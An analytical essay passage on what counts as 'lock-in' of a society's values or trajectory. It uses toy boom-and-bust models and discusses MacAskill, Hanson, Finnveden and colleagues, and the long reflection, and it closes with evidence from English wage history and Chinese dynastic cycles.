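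The study's data on real behaviour came from WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The study removed nearly 98,000 conversations that appeared to come from automated use, extracted the concepts in the rest and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Its main measure of diversity ranges from 0, when the concepts in people's messages are all identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. The analysis concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most connected with morality, politics or religion.

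They first tested whether diversity fell over time. For these value-laden concepts, it fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. They then tested whether the trend turned downwards when a new version replaced an old one, as it might if the new version had learned from more recent users. On the main measure, it did at all three replacements for which they had data. When they followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

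Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. They do not know why the drops occurred, and other changes around the same dates might explain them. People's messages to a chatbot also reflect what they want help with, which may change while their beliefs stay the same.

Even perfect data on diversity would not directly measure uncertainty about the future. In a country where everyone agrees today, people might all change their minds next year, so the country's long-run values would still be uncertain. Another country might be permanently divided between two parties that take turns in office. Its opinions would be more diverse, but its future would be easier to predict. A boom-and-bust society could also combine lasting variety with a settled pattern, and a measure of diversity alone would not show this.

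## How wide a band still counts as lock-in

If a band can be as wide as we like, every society stays within one and is locked in to something. Ours, for example, has always had people in it. But a narrow band would exclude a collapse that wipes out most of a society's wealth, so the boom-and-bust society would not be locked in. Anyone who wants to say that the boom-and-bust cycle is locked in and that most societies are not has to explain how wide a band can be.

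### A pleasant society that lasts

MacAskill raises this problem with his common-sense utopia, the pleasant society among the five test cases. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which he wrote with Guive Assadi, describes it more fully. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many groups and cultures to choose from. They bargain instead of fighting, nature has recovered, and science keeps advancing without putting the world at risk.

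Suppose this lasts for five thousand years. If historians sort societies only into "pleasant" and "unpleasant", they will find the same state at the end as at the beginning. By that description the utopia persists, although MacAskill's intuition is that it isn't locked in. If the historians also record which theories scientists believe and which customs people follow, hardly any two centuries will look alike. At that level of detail the utopia doesn't persist, but a boom doesn't either.

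Formation Research's error bounds set the range within which a feature counts as unchanged. Suppose that average income stays between £80,000 and £100,000 in the utopia but swings between £3,000 and £30,000 in the boom-and-bust society. The utopia's income varies less, both in pounds and as a ratio, so any bounds wide enough for the boom-and-bust society's income to count as constant would also make the utopia's count as constant. No single width therefore gives both of MacAskill's verdicts, that the boom-and-bust society is locked in and the utopia is not.

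Formation Research plans to set its bounds case by case, so it could use wide ones for the cycle and tight ones for the utopia. But it would need a reason for the difference. If the only reason is that the cycle seems locked in and the utopia doesn't, the bounds add nothing to that intuition.

Knowledge is a better feature to measure. Suppose that people in the cycle forget in each bust what they learned in the boom before it. Their knowledge stays within fixed bounds, while the utopia's knowledge eventually exceeds any bounds set at the start. By this measure, the cycle is locked in and the utopia is not, which matches MacAskill's intuitions. But the measure works only while there is more to discover. Once scientists in the utopia had learned everything they could, their knowledge would stay constant and the utopia would count as locked in, even though its people would be as free as before.

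### Choosing a width

The example suggests starting with the features people care about and making the band wide enough to ignore everything else. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than whether a particular person or regime stays in power. He includes values that come with a method for revising them. For example, a ruling group might change its moral opinions every century, but always by consulting the same holy book. Whether historians saw constant change or none would depend on whether they tracked the opinions or the method.

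It is hard to say how wide the band should be because people can reasonably care about different features of a society. A family living in the cycle cares a great deal about whether the next fifty years will bring plenty or hunger, so it needs a description that separates booms from busts. Someone who hopes that humanity will settle the galaxy may care only about whether civilisation ever leaves Earth, and can treat a thousand booms and busts as one unchanging condition.

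Another approach is to compare the band with what was possible before, as the definitions based on reachable futures and on uncertainty do. But how narrow the band looks then depends on the scale. Suppose that average income in an open society could have ended up anywhere between £300 and £3 million. The cycle's band covers less than 1% of that range in pounds, but a quarter of it if every tenfold increase counts equally, because the full range contains four tenfold increases and the band contains one.

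Value could be the scale, since income matters mainly for its effect on people's lives. Two states would then count as the same if they were about equally good, and a society would be locked in if the value of its future would very probably stay within a narrow range. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse sort futures this way in another essay of the *Better Futures* series. They define a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "near-best" future has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. Two near-best futures could be about equally good but have different governments, populations and ways of life.

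### When the swings average out

Suppose a century of boom is worth 10, a century of bust is worth −4 and a century of frozen dictatorship is worth 3, where 0 is the value of an empty world. In the version of the four-state model without leaks, each century of the cycle is independently a boom or a bust with equal probability. The cycle is therefore worth (10 − 4) / 2 = 3 a century on average, the same as the dictatorship.

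Each century in the cycle is 7 points above or below that average. The average over n centuries is likely to be much closer to 3, with a standard deviation of 7 / √n, or 0.7 over a hundred centuries.

Whether that is small enough to ignore depends on the alternative. Suppose that the cycle's rival is a steady society worth 5 every century.

| Centuries | Standard deviation of the cycle's average | Chance that the cycle averages more than 5 |
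|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | Practically zero |

Over one century, the cycle has an even chance of beating the steady society, because the century might be a boom. Over a hundred centuries, the cycle will almost never come out ahead, because the standard deviation of its average is by then much smaller than the 2-point gap between the two societies. The swings therefore no longer matter for this comparison. If the gap were only 0.2 points, it would take ten thousand centuries for them to matter as little.

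The total value of the cycle becomes less certain with time. Its standard deviation rises from 7 after one century to 70 after a hundred centuries. But the expected total grows faster, from 3 to 300, so the uncertainty shrinks as a proportion of the expected total.

These figures also depend on how long each phase lasts. If every boom or bust had a 90% chance of continuing into the next century, the standard deviation would be about 2 after a hundred centuries and would take about nine hundred centuries to fall to 0.7. The longer a society's booms and busts last, the longer the horizon must be before anyone can treat its value as settled.

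By this measure, the cycle and the dictatorship are both locked in to a long-run average of 3. Without leaks, the open society must eventually either enter the cycle or freeze, so its long-run average is also 3. The strange result is that its value is locked in even though its future is still open in every other respect.

If a frozen century were worth −2 instead, it would matter a great deal which way the open society went. So whether entering the cycle settles anything about value depends partly on how bad the dictatorship would have been. Like the definition based on uncertainty, this one is more useful for deciding what to prevent than for asking whether people in the cycle are stuck.

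### What the average leaves out

The average is a poor guide for anyone who cares most about the worst periods. No century under the dictatorship is worth less than 3, but about half of the cycle's centuries are worth −4. The average is an even worse guide over a longer horizon, because it becomes steadier while the longest unbroken run of busts grows. That run will typically last about six centuries in a horizon of a hundred centuries, and about nine in a horizon of a thousand.

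Averaging also ignores fairness between generations. People who live and die during a bust get nothing from a boom that begins two hundred years later. Suppose someone gives extra weight to the worst-off by counting every point below zero twice. A bust is then worth −8, and the cycle averages 1 point a century while the dictatorship still averages 3. That gap doesn't shrink over time. The cycle is still locked in because its value is still predictable, but that value is now considerably lower than the dictatorship's.

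People may also disagree about the length of the whole scale. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, common sense suggests that the utopia has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. The paper supports this with a choice between having the utopia for certain and taking a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better still. Intuitively, no future is good enough to justify taking the gamble. If we should judge gambles by their expected value, this intuition implies that no future is more than a thousand times as good as the utopia.

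The result is very different if value increases in proportion to the number of happy people. The paper estimates that about 10²² star systems are within reach, so a utopia around one star would have about one part in 10²² of the value of a universe full of similar utopias. On that scale, utopia, dictatorship, boom and bust on a single planet differ so little that a society moving among all four forever would stay within an extremely narrow band of value. Measuring the band by value therefore doesn't remove the problem of granularity, because the right level of detail depends on a theory of what makes a future good.

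### Neutral attractors

A band can also be so wide that a society could stay inside it whether its future is good or bad. An early version of Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* calls this possibility "Neutral Attractors". A large interstellar civilisation might be very persistent, but healthy norms and institutions within it might not be. If civilisations move unpredictably between high-value and low-value conditions, the expected value of having one could be close to zero, and people today could have lasting effects on the far future that wouldn't matter.

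The boom-and-bust society becomes an example if a bust is worth −10 instead of −4. The cycle then averages 0, the same as an empty world. Preventing its extinction would make a lasting difference to whether anybody existed, but adding up the value of each century would show no expected gain. This depends on the good and bad centuries balancing almost exactly, which would be a coincidence. Even an average of 0.1 a century adds up to 1,000 over ten thousand centuries.

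Tarsney left the problem for later work. He suspected that the more serious challenge to predictable influence comes from states that don't last and whose effects are cancelled by later events.

In a note, he mentions a related case caused by uncertainty rather than wandering. People might think that a far-future civilisation is equally likely to be very good or just as bad. Suppose that it will be worth either 10 every century or −10 every century, with equal probability, and will never change. Its expected value is 0, the same as that of a society whose value is set to 10 or −10 by a coin toss each century.

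But the two cases call for different actions. If the civilisation will never change, raising the probability of the good version from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 to the expected value of every century that follows. In the coin-tossing society, turning one bad century into a good one gains 20 points, but the next century is still a coin toss. "A civilisation exists" and "a civilisation with an expected value of zero" each describe both cases. To be useful for deciding what to do, a description must distinguish between them.

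Someone in the coin-tossing society could still try to change the odds. If 60% of centuries were good, the average would rise from 0 to 2. The new odds might last even though no good century did.

### Whether a middling future can last

*Beyond Existential Risk* is largely an argument against describing the future too coarsely. It criticises a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls Maxipok: people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This rule divides all possible futures into two groups and leaves out differences within each group, which does no harm if those differences are small.

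An assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy" would justify this. Under Dichotomy, the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people do could move it to a point in between. If Dichotomy is true, no society can be locked in to a middling level of value.

They test the rule on a choice about world government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. The paper divides the overall gain from an action x into two parts:

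gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it, and b marks what happens if nobody acts. The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making surviving futures better.

If K_b is 100, the government adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 point by preventing extinction and subtracts 1 × (100 − 95) = 5 points by making the future worse, for a net loss of 4 points. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government, because the principle is based only on the 1-point gain. Anyone who used error bounds of 5% on the value of the future would make a similar mistake, since 95 and 100 would count as the same outcome. MacAskill and Assadi suggest paying attention to much smaller differences, with a threshold of one part in a thousand of the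 future's expected value.

The paper discusses several defences of Dichotomy. One compares good futures to a planet whose gravity captures anything that comes close enough. Perhaps any civilisation that achieves even 1% of the possible value will gradually improve until it achieves 90%. A wide range of starting points would then lead to a narrow range of results. The paper's definition of lock-in covers entering either a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave or the "basin of attraction" of such a state. A society could therefore be locked in while still changing a great deal on its way to that state.

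MacAskill and Assadi doubt that the pull towards good futures is so strong. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid learning it to keep their present goals. Such a dictator could hold the world at almost any level of value.

Another defence is that value has a low upper limit, so most surviving civilisations will end up close to it. The paper argues that there is no matching lower limit. A future full of suffering seems to get worse without limit as the number of victims grows, so bad futures could differ enormously from one another. A third defence is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as valuable as nearly all other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but argue that middling futures are possible even if it is true.

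Their reason is that different groups may divide up the universe and, if star systems are easy to defend, keep their shares. Suppose the groups controlling a third of all resources use them in the best possible way, and the rest produce almost nothing of value. The future would then be worth about a third of the best possible one for as long as the division lasted, even though each territory was either excellent or nearly worthless. Similarly, the boom-and-bust society averages 3 a century, though no single century is worth 3.

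One might object that this only shows how hard the total is to influence. If there are a thousand equal territories, each with an even chance of being worth 100 or 0, their average will be about 50, with a standard deviation of only 1.6. With four territories, the standard deviation would be 25. With very many territories, nearly all futures in which civilisation survives long enough to spread would be about equally good, so surviving until then would matter most.

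But an average can be predictable and still easy to change. If each territory's chance of being worth 100 rises from 50% to 51%, the expected average rises from 50 to 51, however many territories there are. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a similar point about the start of space settlement, when giving slightly more influence to better moral views could slightly improve the whole long-term future.

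A defender of Maxipok could adopt a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the things that could become locked in and make the future worse would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. These would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so sorting futures into two groups would usually lead to good decisions. A few exceptions, such as the world government or a divided universe, would not refute Maxipok as a rule of thumb.

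MacAskill and Assadi reply to the stronger version partly by appealing to uncertainty. Someone who thinks Dichotomy may be true, but also takes seriously views on which the future could have any level of value, should give some probability to middling futures. They acknowledge that Dichotomy could still dominate the calculation if the best futures would be far better given Dichotomy than given the other views. The appeal to uncertainty has less force against the weaker version, which claims only that middling futures are uncommon.

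The boom-and-bust society would be one of the exceptions. If the best it could have achieved was an unbroken boom worth 10 a century, a cycle worth 3 a century leaves it with 30% of that value. It has lost most of what it could have had, but 30% is still three times the defender's threshold of one tenth.

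## Whether lock-in means that change is impossible or only that it will not happen

The fourth test case is a ruler with complete power who could change society's direction at any time but never does. The army would obey, and officials would rewrite the laws within a day. This society is not locked in if lock-in means that change is impossible, but it may have been locked in since the ruler took power if lock-in means that change is very improbable.

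MacAskill prefers the second reading, that change will not happen. The term "lock-in" suggests a state that society can't escape, perhaps because nobody has a good way out. That meaning would exclude rulers like this one, a case he considers central.

### Trying and succeeding

The two readings are easier to compare if we split the chance of change into two parts:

chance of change = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds.

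The first part measures willingness and the second measures ability. A definition based on probability uses only their product. The figures below are illustrative probabilities per century.

| Society | Someone tries | The attempt succeeds | Society changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police state | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Ruler who will not change | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Open society | 50% | 40% | 20% |

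People in the police state rebel in most centuries and almost always lose. In the other society, the ruler could probably achieve reform but almost never wants it. *AGI and Lock-in* quotes Ord's phrase "almost impossible to change", which fits the police state much better than the ruler's society. Change is equally unlikely in both, so a forecaster would treat them alike, but the difference matters to someone who wants to free them, because weapons might help in the police state and persuading the ruler might help in the other.

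The ruler's unwillingness to reform also has to last. Suppose the ruler has a 0.1% chance per century of coming to want reform. That is only about one in 36.5 million on any given day, but if it never falls, the chance that the ruler goes a million years without wanting reform is just 0.005%. In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values fixed. People change their values within a single lifetime, and firms, cities and nations can outlive their members while their values change greatly.

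A ruler who will never change needs something to keep their wishes fixed. MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could choose to be so certain of their beliefs that no evidence would change them. Someone could also choose a preference that includes the wish to keep it, such as wanting to obey a particular teacher and wanting to go on wanting that. After such an edit, it is hard to say whether the ruler is unable to change or only unwilling.

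### Whose options count

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object to Ord's wording because it depends on whether somebody is able to make a change. Anyone applying it has to decide who counts as somebody and which options each of them has. This is often difficult, for example with beings created to dislike certain changes, a case they give.

Krakovna and colleagues' reachability measure for AI agents has the same gap when applied to societies. It takes the highest achievable chance of getting from one state to another, so using it requires specifying who makes the choices. If the ruler makes them, the chance of reaching a new constitution this century is 90%. If only the subjects do, and a revolt would succeed one time in a thousand, the chance is 0.1%.

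It doesn't help much to call a change possible whenever everyone acting together could make it. Tyrants and their victims could always end a tyranny together, so hardly any tyranny would count as locked in. Or suppose ten rival powers could all disarm at once, but none dares to disarm alone. Whether disarmament is possible depends on whether the ten count as one agent. A forecaster can estimate whether they will disarm without settling that question.

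Designed populations are a harder case for Ord's wording. MacAskill thinks that after AGI, the subjects of a dictatorship would more likely support it than secretly hate it, because its makers would have chosen their preferences. People often imagine a future dictatorship as more like the one in *The Handmaid's Tale*, which much of the population secretly hates. A regime whose subjects were certain never to rebel would not need secret police, so a determined rebel might be able to overthrow it in a week. If lock-in depends only on whether people are able to change the regime, this one is less locked in than a police state, even though it is more likely to last.

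A defender of Ord could reply that being able to do something includes being able to want to do it. We say that a person with a severe phobia of flying can't board a plane, even though they are physically able to. In that sense, the designed subjects can't rebel. But a ruler with edited preferences can't reform either, so the two definitions agree about nearly every case. They still disagree about a ruler who could come to want something different but happens never to.

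### What makes lock-in objectionable

Defining lock-in by probability also has a weakness, which Finnveden and his co-authors concede. The definition can't distinguish a society that rashly fixed its values from a thoughtful one.

| | Have seriously mistaken values | Correct the mistake | Keep the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rash societies | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| 1,000 thoughtful societies | 5 | 5 | 0 |

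Only five societies in each group ever change their values, but nearly half of the rash societies keep a serious mistake forever, while none of the thoughtful ones do. An observer who knew only how many societies change their values would call both groups equally locked in.

The rash and thoughtful societies differ in how likely they would be to change if they had a good reason to. That chance is 1% for the rash societies and 100% for the thoughtful ones, and a low chance seems closest to what people object to about lock-in. Ability and willingness don't explain the difference between the two, since the rash societies may be able to change and their people may be content, as the designed subjects are.

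It would be awkward as a definition, though, because someone would have to know which values were mistaken before saying whether a society was locked in, and people with different moral views would give different answers. The chance of correction can also look high when no correction will ever happen. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a cautious institution could protect its AI systems' values by keeping the systems away from anything that might change them. In the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy. Its systems might respond well to a good argument but would never encounter one. A fair test would have to include whether good reasons are likely to reach the people or systems in charge.

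Lukas Gloor raises a related problem in an article excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). Some people argue that humanity should first avoid extinction and let later generations decide what to do with the future. Those generations could choose not to settle space if they concluded that it would cause too much suffering. Gloor replies that this option helps mainly when careful, altruistic people are in charge, and that in those futures most of the danger has already passed. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control.

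### Societies designed to change within limits

Some proposals try to keep a society responsive to good reasons by making it hard to change in any other way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few "endorsed sources of change", such as voting or moral reflection. A dominant state with loyal AI systems could prevent revolutions and still let its people change the political system through elections. Building such a state might take some of the same methods as making one set of values permanent.

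A republic might have AI guardians that stop anyone from ever cancelling an election. Its voters could still raise and cut taxes, ban alcohol and allow it again, and after a thousand years they may have replaced every law. If the founders let voters abolish voting, one bad election could undo the arrangement, but if they forbid it, they close off a future that a later majority might want.

In the interviews that MichaelA collects, MacAskill imagines a long reflection in which perhaps ten billion people take part for ten thousand years before anyone settles the stars. If civilisation lasts a billion years, the reflection would take up one part in a hundred thousand of its history. He wants "as little locked in as possible" during this time, and that includes the method of moral reasoning. He would think it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. They could offer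 arguments, but people would make the judgements, at least at first.

Safety is the exception. *What is existential security?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's plan for humanity, in which the reflection begins only once existential risk "is low and stays low".

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one example of a viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes both a wide variety of possible futures and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its institutions.

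In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a footnoted version of the essay, MacAskill (2026) also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with an even chance of the best outcome or a worthless one meets this standard, but so does a society frozen forever at 60% of the best value. The frozen society is not on the way to anything better, so the definition alone doesn't capture the idea of an intermediate stage.

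All three societies keep moving within limits, and the four definitions describe them differently.

| | Persistence | Confinement | Loss of reachable futures | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded republic | Voting is locked in, but laws are not | Locked in to what voters may choose | Has lost rule by coup, and perhaps the option to end voting | Settles how people will decide, but not what |
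| Long reflection | Safety is locked in while it lasts | Locked in only if it never ends | Has lost little if it ends, and a great deal if it doesn't | Settles little before it reaches a conclusion |
| Viatopia | May be too brief to count | Not locked in, because society is meant to move on | Has lost mainly bad futures | Makes a good outcome more likely, but leaves its form open |

The viatopia may be brief because, as MacAskill points out, superintelligent help could make the reflection much quicker.

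### The lock-in paradox

All three proposals rely on making some things permanent, or at least hard to reverse, to keep others open. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" in a passage of *What We Owe the Future* that Overcoming Bias reproduces. He says we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that if nobody acted, cultural evolution would decide the future, and the ideologies that produced the most military power would suppress the others.

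His remedies include certain forms of free speech, more political experimentation, and perhaps international rules against any country becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market. He also thinks the content of a lock-in matters. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a critical blog post, quotes his advice that if lock-in will happen anyway, we should push towards open-minded and "morally exploratory" values.

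The four-state model can show why a limit might keep more futures open than it closes. In the version without leaks, suppose the open state is divided into ten ways of life, each reachable from all the others. With boom, bust and frozen, that makes thirteen states. Now suppose a guard prevents the open society from freezing or entering the boom-bust cycle. The guard immediately reduces the number of reachable states from thirteen to ten, so it is a small lock-in by the reachability definition.

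After ten centuries the comparison is reversed. The society without the guard has an average of 2.7 states within reach, compared with ten for the guarded society. The unguarded society has an 11% chance of still being open, with thirteen states within reach. Otherwise it is about equally likely to be in the cycle, where it can reach two states, or frozen, where it can reach one.

The guard settles whether society stays open, but it can also make almost everything else about the distant future harder to predict. The uncertainty about an unguarded society's distant state was 1.5 bits. For a guarded society that is equally likely to have any of the ten ways of life, it is 3.3 bits.

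### Who guards the limits

This calculation assumes that the guard never itself freezes society. Hanson's main objection, in the same Overcoming Bias post, is that any central power strong enough to promote a long reflection or stop nations from competing might do so. He complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. Competition might also make values converge in the long run, but Hanson guesses that they would converge much faster under a central power that regulated competition.

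His objection can be added to the model as a chance that the guard freezes society in any given century.

| Chance per century that the guard freezes society | Average number of states within reach after ten centuries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 16% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 2.1 |

Without a guard, the average was 2.7. In this model, a guard is worse than none if the risk is above about 16% per century. Hanson's guess is, in effect, that real guards would exceed that threshold, while MacAskill assumes in his proposals that they would not. No society has ever had such a guard, so there is no record from which to estimate the risk. The model also treats all states as equally worth keeping, and someone who thought a permanent dictatorship was far worse than the cycle would accept less risk.

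Hanson (2021) had already argued against the proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, and a forum discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, quotes his reasons. He argues that ordinary choices by many people often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and would deserve to be called world government. He also expects that people would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group might be able to veto that, and the reflection could go on forever.

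Suppose that five hundred groups must all agree to end the reflection, and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is only 0.7%. Repeated votes would eventually succeed if the objectors were different each time, but not if one group always refused. In that case, the groups could end the reflection at any time but never would, much like the ruler who will not change.

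One participant in the forum discussion answered that a long reflection could allow many changes that were extremely hard to reverse, as long as it kept truth-seeking at its centre and forbade changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another replied that perhaps only extinction is irreversible if resources and coordination are no obstacle. A rule against strictly irreversible changes would then forbid very little, but extending it to every change that is hard to reverse would forbid much of ordinary history. Whoever enforced the rule would have to set a threshold of difficulty between these extremes, and that choice would itself shape the future.

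The guard might also have to make large decisions before the reflection could start. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an objection by Felix Stocker and Hanson that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and human enhancement. The reflection was supposed to come before those decisions.

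A partial answer is to start with short commitments. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that the leading country could pause frontier AI development for one month and then decide whether it needed another. Alternatively, an international convention could spend a month writing a temporary constitution that lasted a year, after which the delegates would renegotiate it. The deliberation would last only as long as it needed to. This is a better use of what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", because each short period of reflection makes a longer one possible.

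In a comment on the post, Jacob Watts objects that a series of ever longer constitutions might gradually lead to lock-in. He also notes that leaders who are entrenching themselves want more power throughout, while people who are reflecting may want something else by the end of each period. That possibility makes an endless series of renewals less certain, but it also means that the delegates might stop reflecting too early.

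Even a guard with no wish to rule would have to make judgements that favoured some values over others. One of MacAskill's conditions is that better arguments should win over time. Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everyone accepted it. Until then, whoever designs the debate has to decide what counts as a good argument, and a society could be open only to the kinds of persuasion its designers approved.

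Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* suggests limits that no single guardian would have to enforce. It criticises MacAskill for neglecting institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity, and argues that many values can exist side by side without permanent war. MacAskill does mention Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, none can impose its own on the others, and anyone may leave. The easily defended territories that Forethought describes might protect such communities from one another without a central power, but they would not help a person whose own community refused to let them leave.

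## Whether fluctuating societies have stayed within bounds

The chance of escaping the boom-and-bust cycle in the four-state model was an assumption. There is some historical evidence about real chances of escape, because several economies and political orders fluctuated for centuries and seemed to keep returning to where they started.

### The Malthusian economy

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus described the best-known case in 1798. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Pay then regulates itself in four steps.

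1. A plague or famine kills many people. The survivors have more land each, so their pay rises.
2. Better-paid people marry earlier, have more children and lose fewer of them to hunger and disease.
3. The population grows, land per worker shrinks, and pay falls.
4. Pay stops falling at the level where births just match deaths. If it drops below that level, the population shrinks and pay recovers.

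The claim that pay always returns to the level at which births match deaths is sometimes called the "iron law of wages". That level need not be close to starvation. If people marry late by custom, for example, births will match deaths at higher pay.

An example with made-up numbers shows how slowly this can work. Suppose daily pay is 100 × A / √N, where A is productivity and N is the population in millions. If A is 1 and N is 4, pay is 50. For each 1% by which pay exceeds 50, the population grows by 0.25% every 25-year generation. Then a plague kills half the population.

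| Years after the plague | Population (millions) | Daily pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 71 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 61 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 300 | 3.5 | 53 |

Pay is still falling back towards 50 three centuries later. Someone living through the second of those centuries would see a slow decline and might not recognise it as the end of a recovery from a plague.

Inventions don't help for long either. If productivity rises once by 10%, pay goes up to 55, the population grows by 21% to 4.84 million, and pay falls back to 50. *What is lock-in?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens this trap to lock-in because limited resources hold back progress until somebody makes a radical innovation.

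### Six centuries of English pay

England has unusually good records for testing this. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, Clark (2005) used the wages of building workers and found that real wages, which are adjusted for prices, had no trend before 1800. They rose a long way after the Black Death and fell again as the population recovered, but builders in the late eighteenth century earned little more in real terms than those in the thirteenth. If daily pay is the right feature to measure, England stayed within bounds for about six hundred years.

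Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues reached a different result in *English Economic Growth* by estimating the country's total output for every year from 1270 and dividing it by the population. They found that income per head grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700, with the fastest growth during the Black Death crisis and in the second half of the seventeenth century, and by 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. Their book *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015) describes a persistent upward trend that doubled income per head by 1700. Income mostly held steady between bursts of growth, so its path was more like a ratchet than a cycle.

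The two sides disagree about how much medieval farms produced. In *Growth or stagnation?*, Clark (2018) points out that the higher growth figures require both farm output and output per farm worker to have risen fourfold. He argues that the real increase must have been much smaller. His tests include whether the harvest of 1300 would have provided enough work for everyone available, and whether a farm worker's output was worth more than the worker earned in a year.

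In their reply, *Clark's Malthus delusion* (2018), Broadberry and colleagues object that Clark starts with the daily pay of adult men and assumes that they always worked the same number of days a year. They say their own figures fit population trends better. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues had already suggested that changes in days worked could reconcile the two series. For example, a labourer on fourpence a day earns 600 pence for 150 days' work and 1,200 pence for 300, so his income can double while his daily pay stays the same. They also doubt that the sharp rise and fall in day wages in the late Middle Ages was typical of living standards in general.

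So daily pay may have stayed within a band while annual income left it. More evidence might settle the factual parts of the dispute, such as the size of the harvest. But if people earned more only by giving up their free days, it would still be debatable whether they had escaped from anything.

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, a third group of economists, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), tried to separate productivity growth from the effects of plague. They estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. They also find that population growth reduced wages only weakly, so wages could stay away from the level set by the iron law for a long time.

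| What is measured | Early period | When the pattern changed |
|---|---|---|
| Builders' daily pay (Clark) | No trend | About 1800 |
| Pay compared with population (Clark) | No technological progress | About 1640 |
| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | No growth | 1600 |
| Income per head (Broadberry and colleagues) | 0.20% growth a year | Faster after 1700 |

On most of these measures, the economy had begun to change long before pay rose above its old range. The earlier example suggests why. If productivity there rises by 2% every decade, pay can stay constant only if the population grows by about 10% a generation, which happens only when pay is about 71. Pay therefore rises to 71 and stops. With productivity growth of 5% a decade, it stops at about 105. The mechanism still works at both rates, but it keeps pay around a higher level. Pay can keep rising only if productivity grows faster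 than the population can, or if higher pay no longer leads families to have more children. In Britain, birth rates began a long decline in the 1870s.

Anyone living at the time would have found this very hard to foresee. Growth of 0.20% a year raises income by about 5% in 25 years, which one bad harvest could hide. Bostrom describes a similar problem with environmental damage, using Jared Diamond's term "creeping normalcy" for a slow trend that people overlook among noisy fluctuations. He also quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found no sign in ancient papyri and tablets that anybody expected material conditions to change, even for the ruling class. Malthus explained the trap just as England was leaving it, when six centuries of flat wages would have seemed to support him.

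The bounds also held through larger swings. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, find that recessions tended to become smaller after about 1670, as the economy grew and became more varied. Even after the Black Death, the largest shock in the series, day wages returned over a long period towards their old level.

### China's dynasties

Imperial China looks more like the boom-and-bust society. In the traditional account, a new dynasty restores order, taxes lightly and repairs the dykes, and farming recovers. Over the next few generations, powerful families shield their land from taxes, and officials grow corrupt and take more from poorer farmers to make up the lost revenue. Floods, famine and rebellion follow, or invaders arrive, and the winner founds the next dynasty. This pattern lasted a little over 2,100 years, from the first unification in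 221 BCE to the last emperor's abdication in 1912, though rival states divided the country for long periods.

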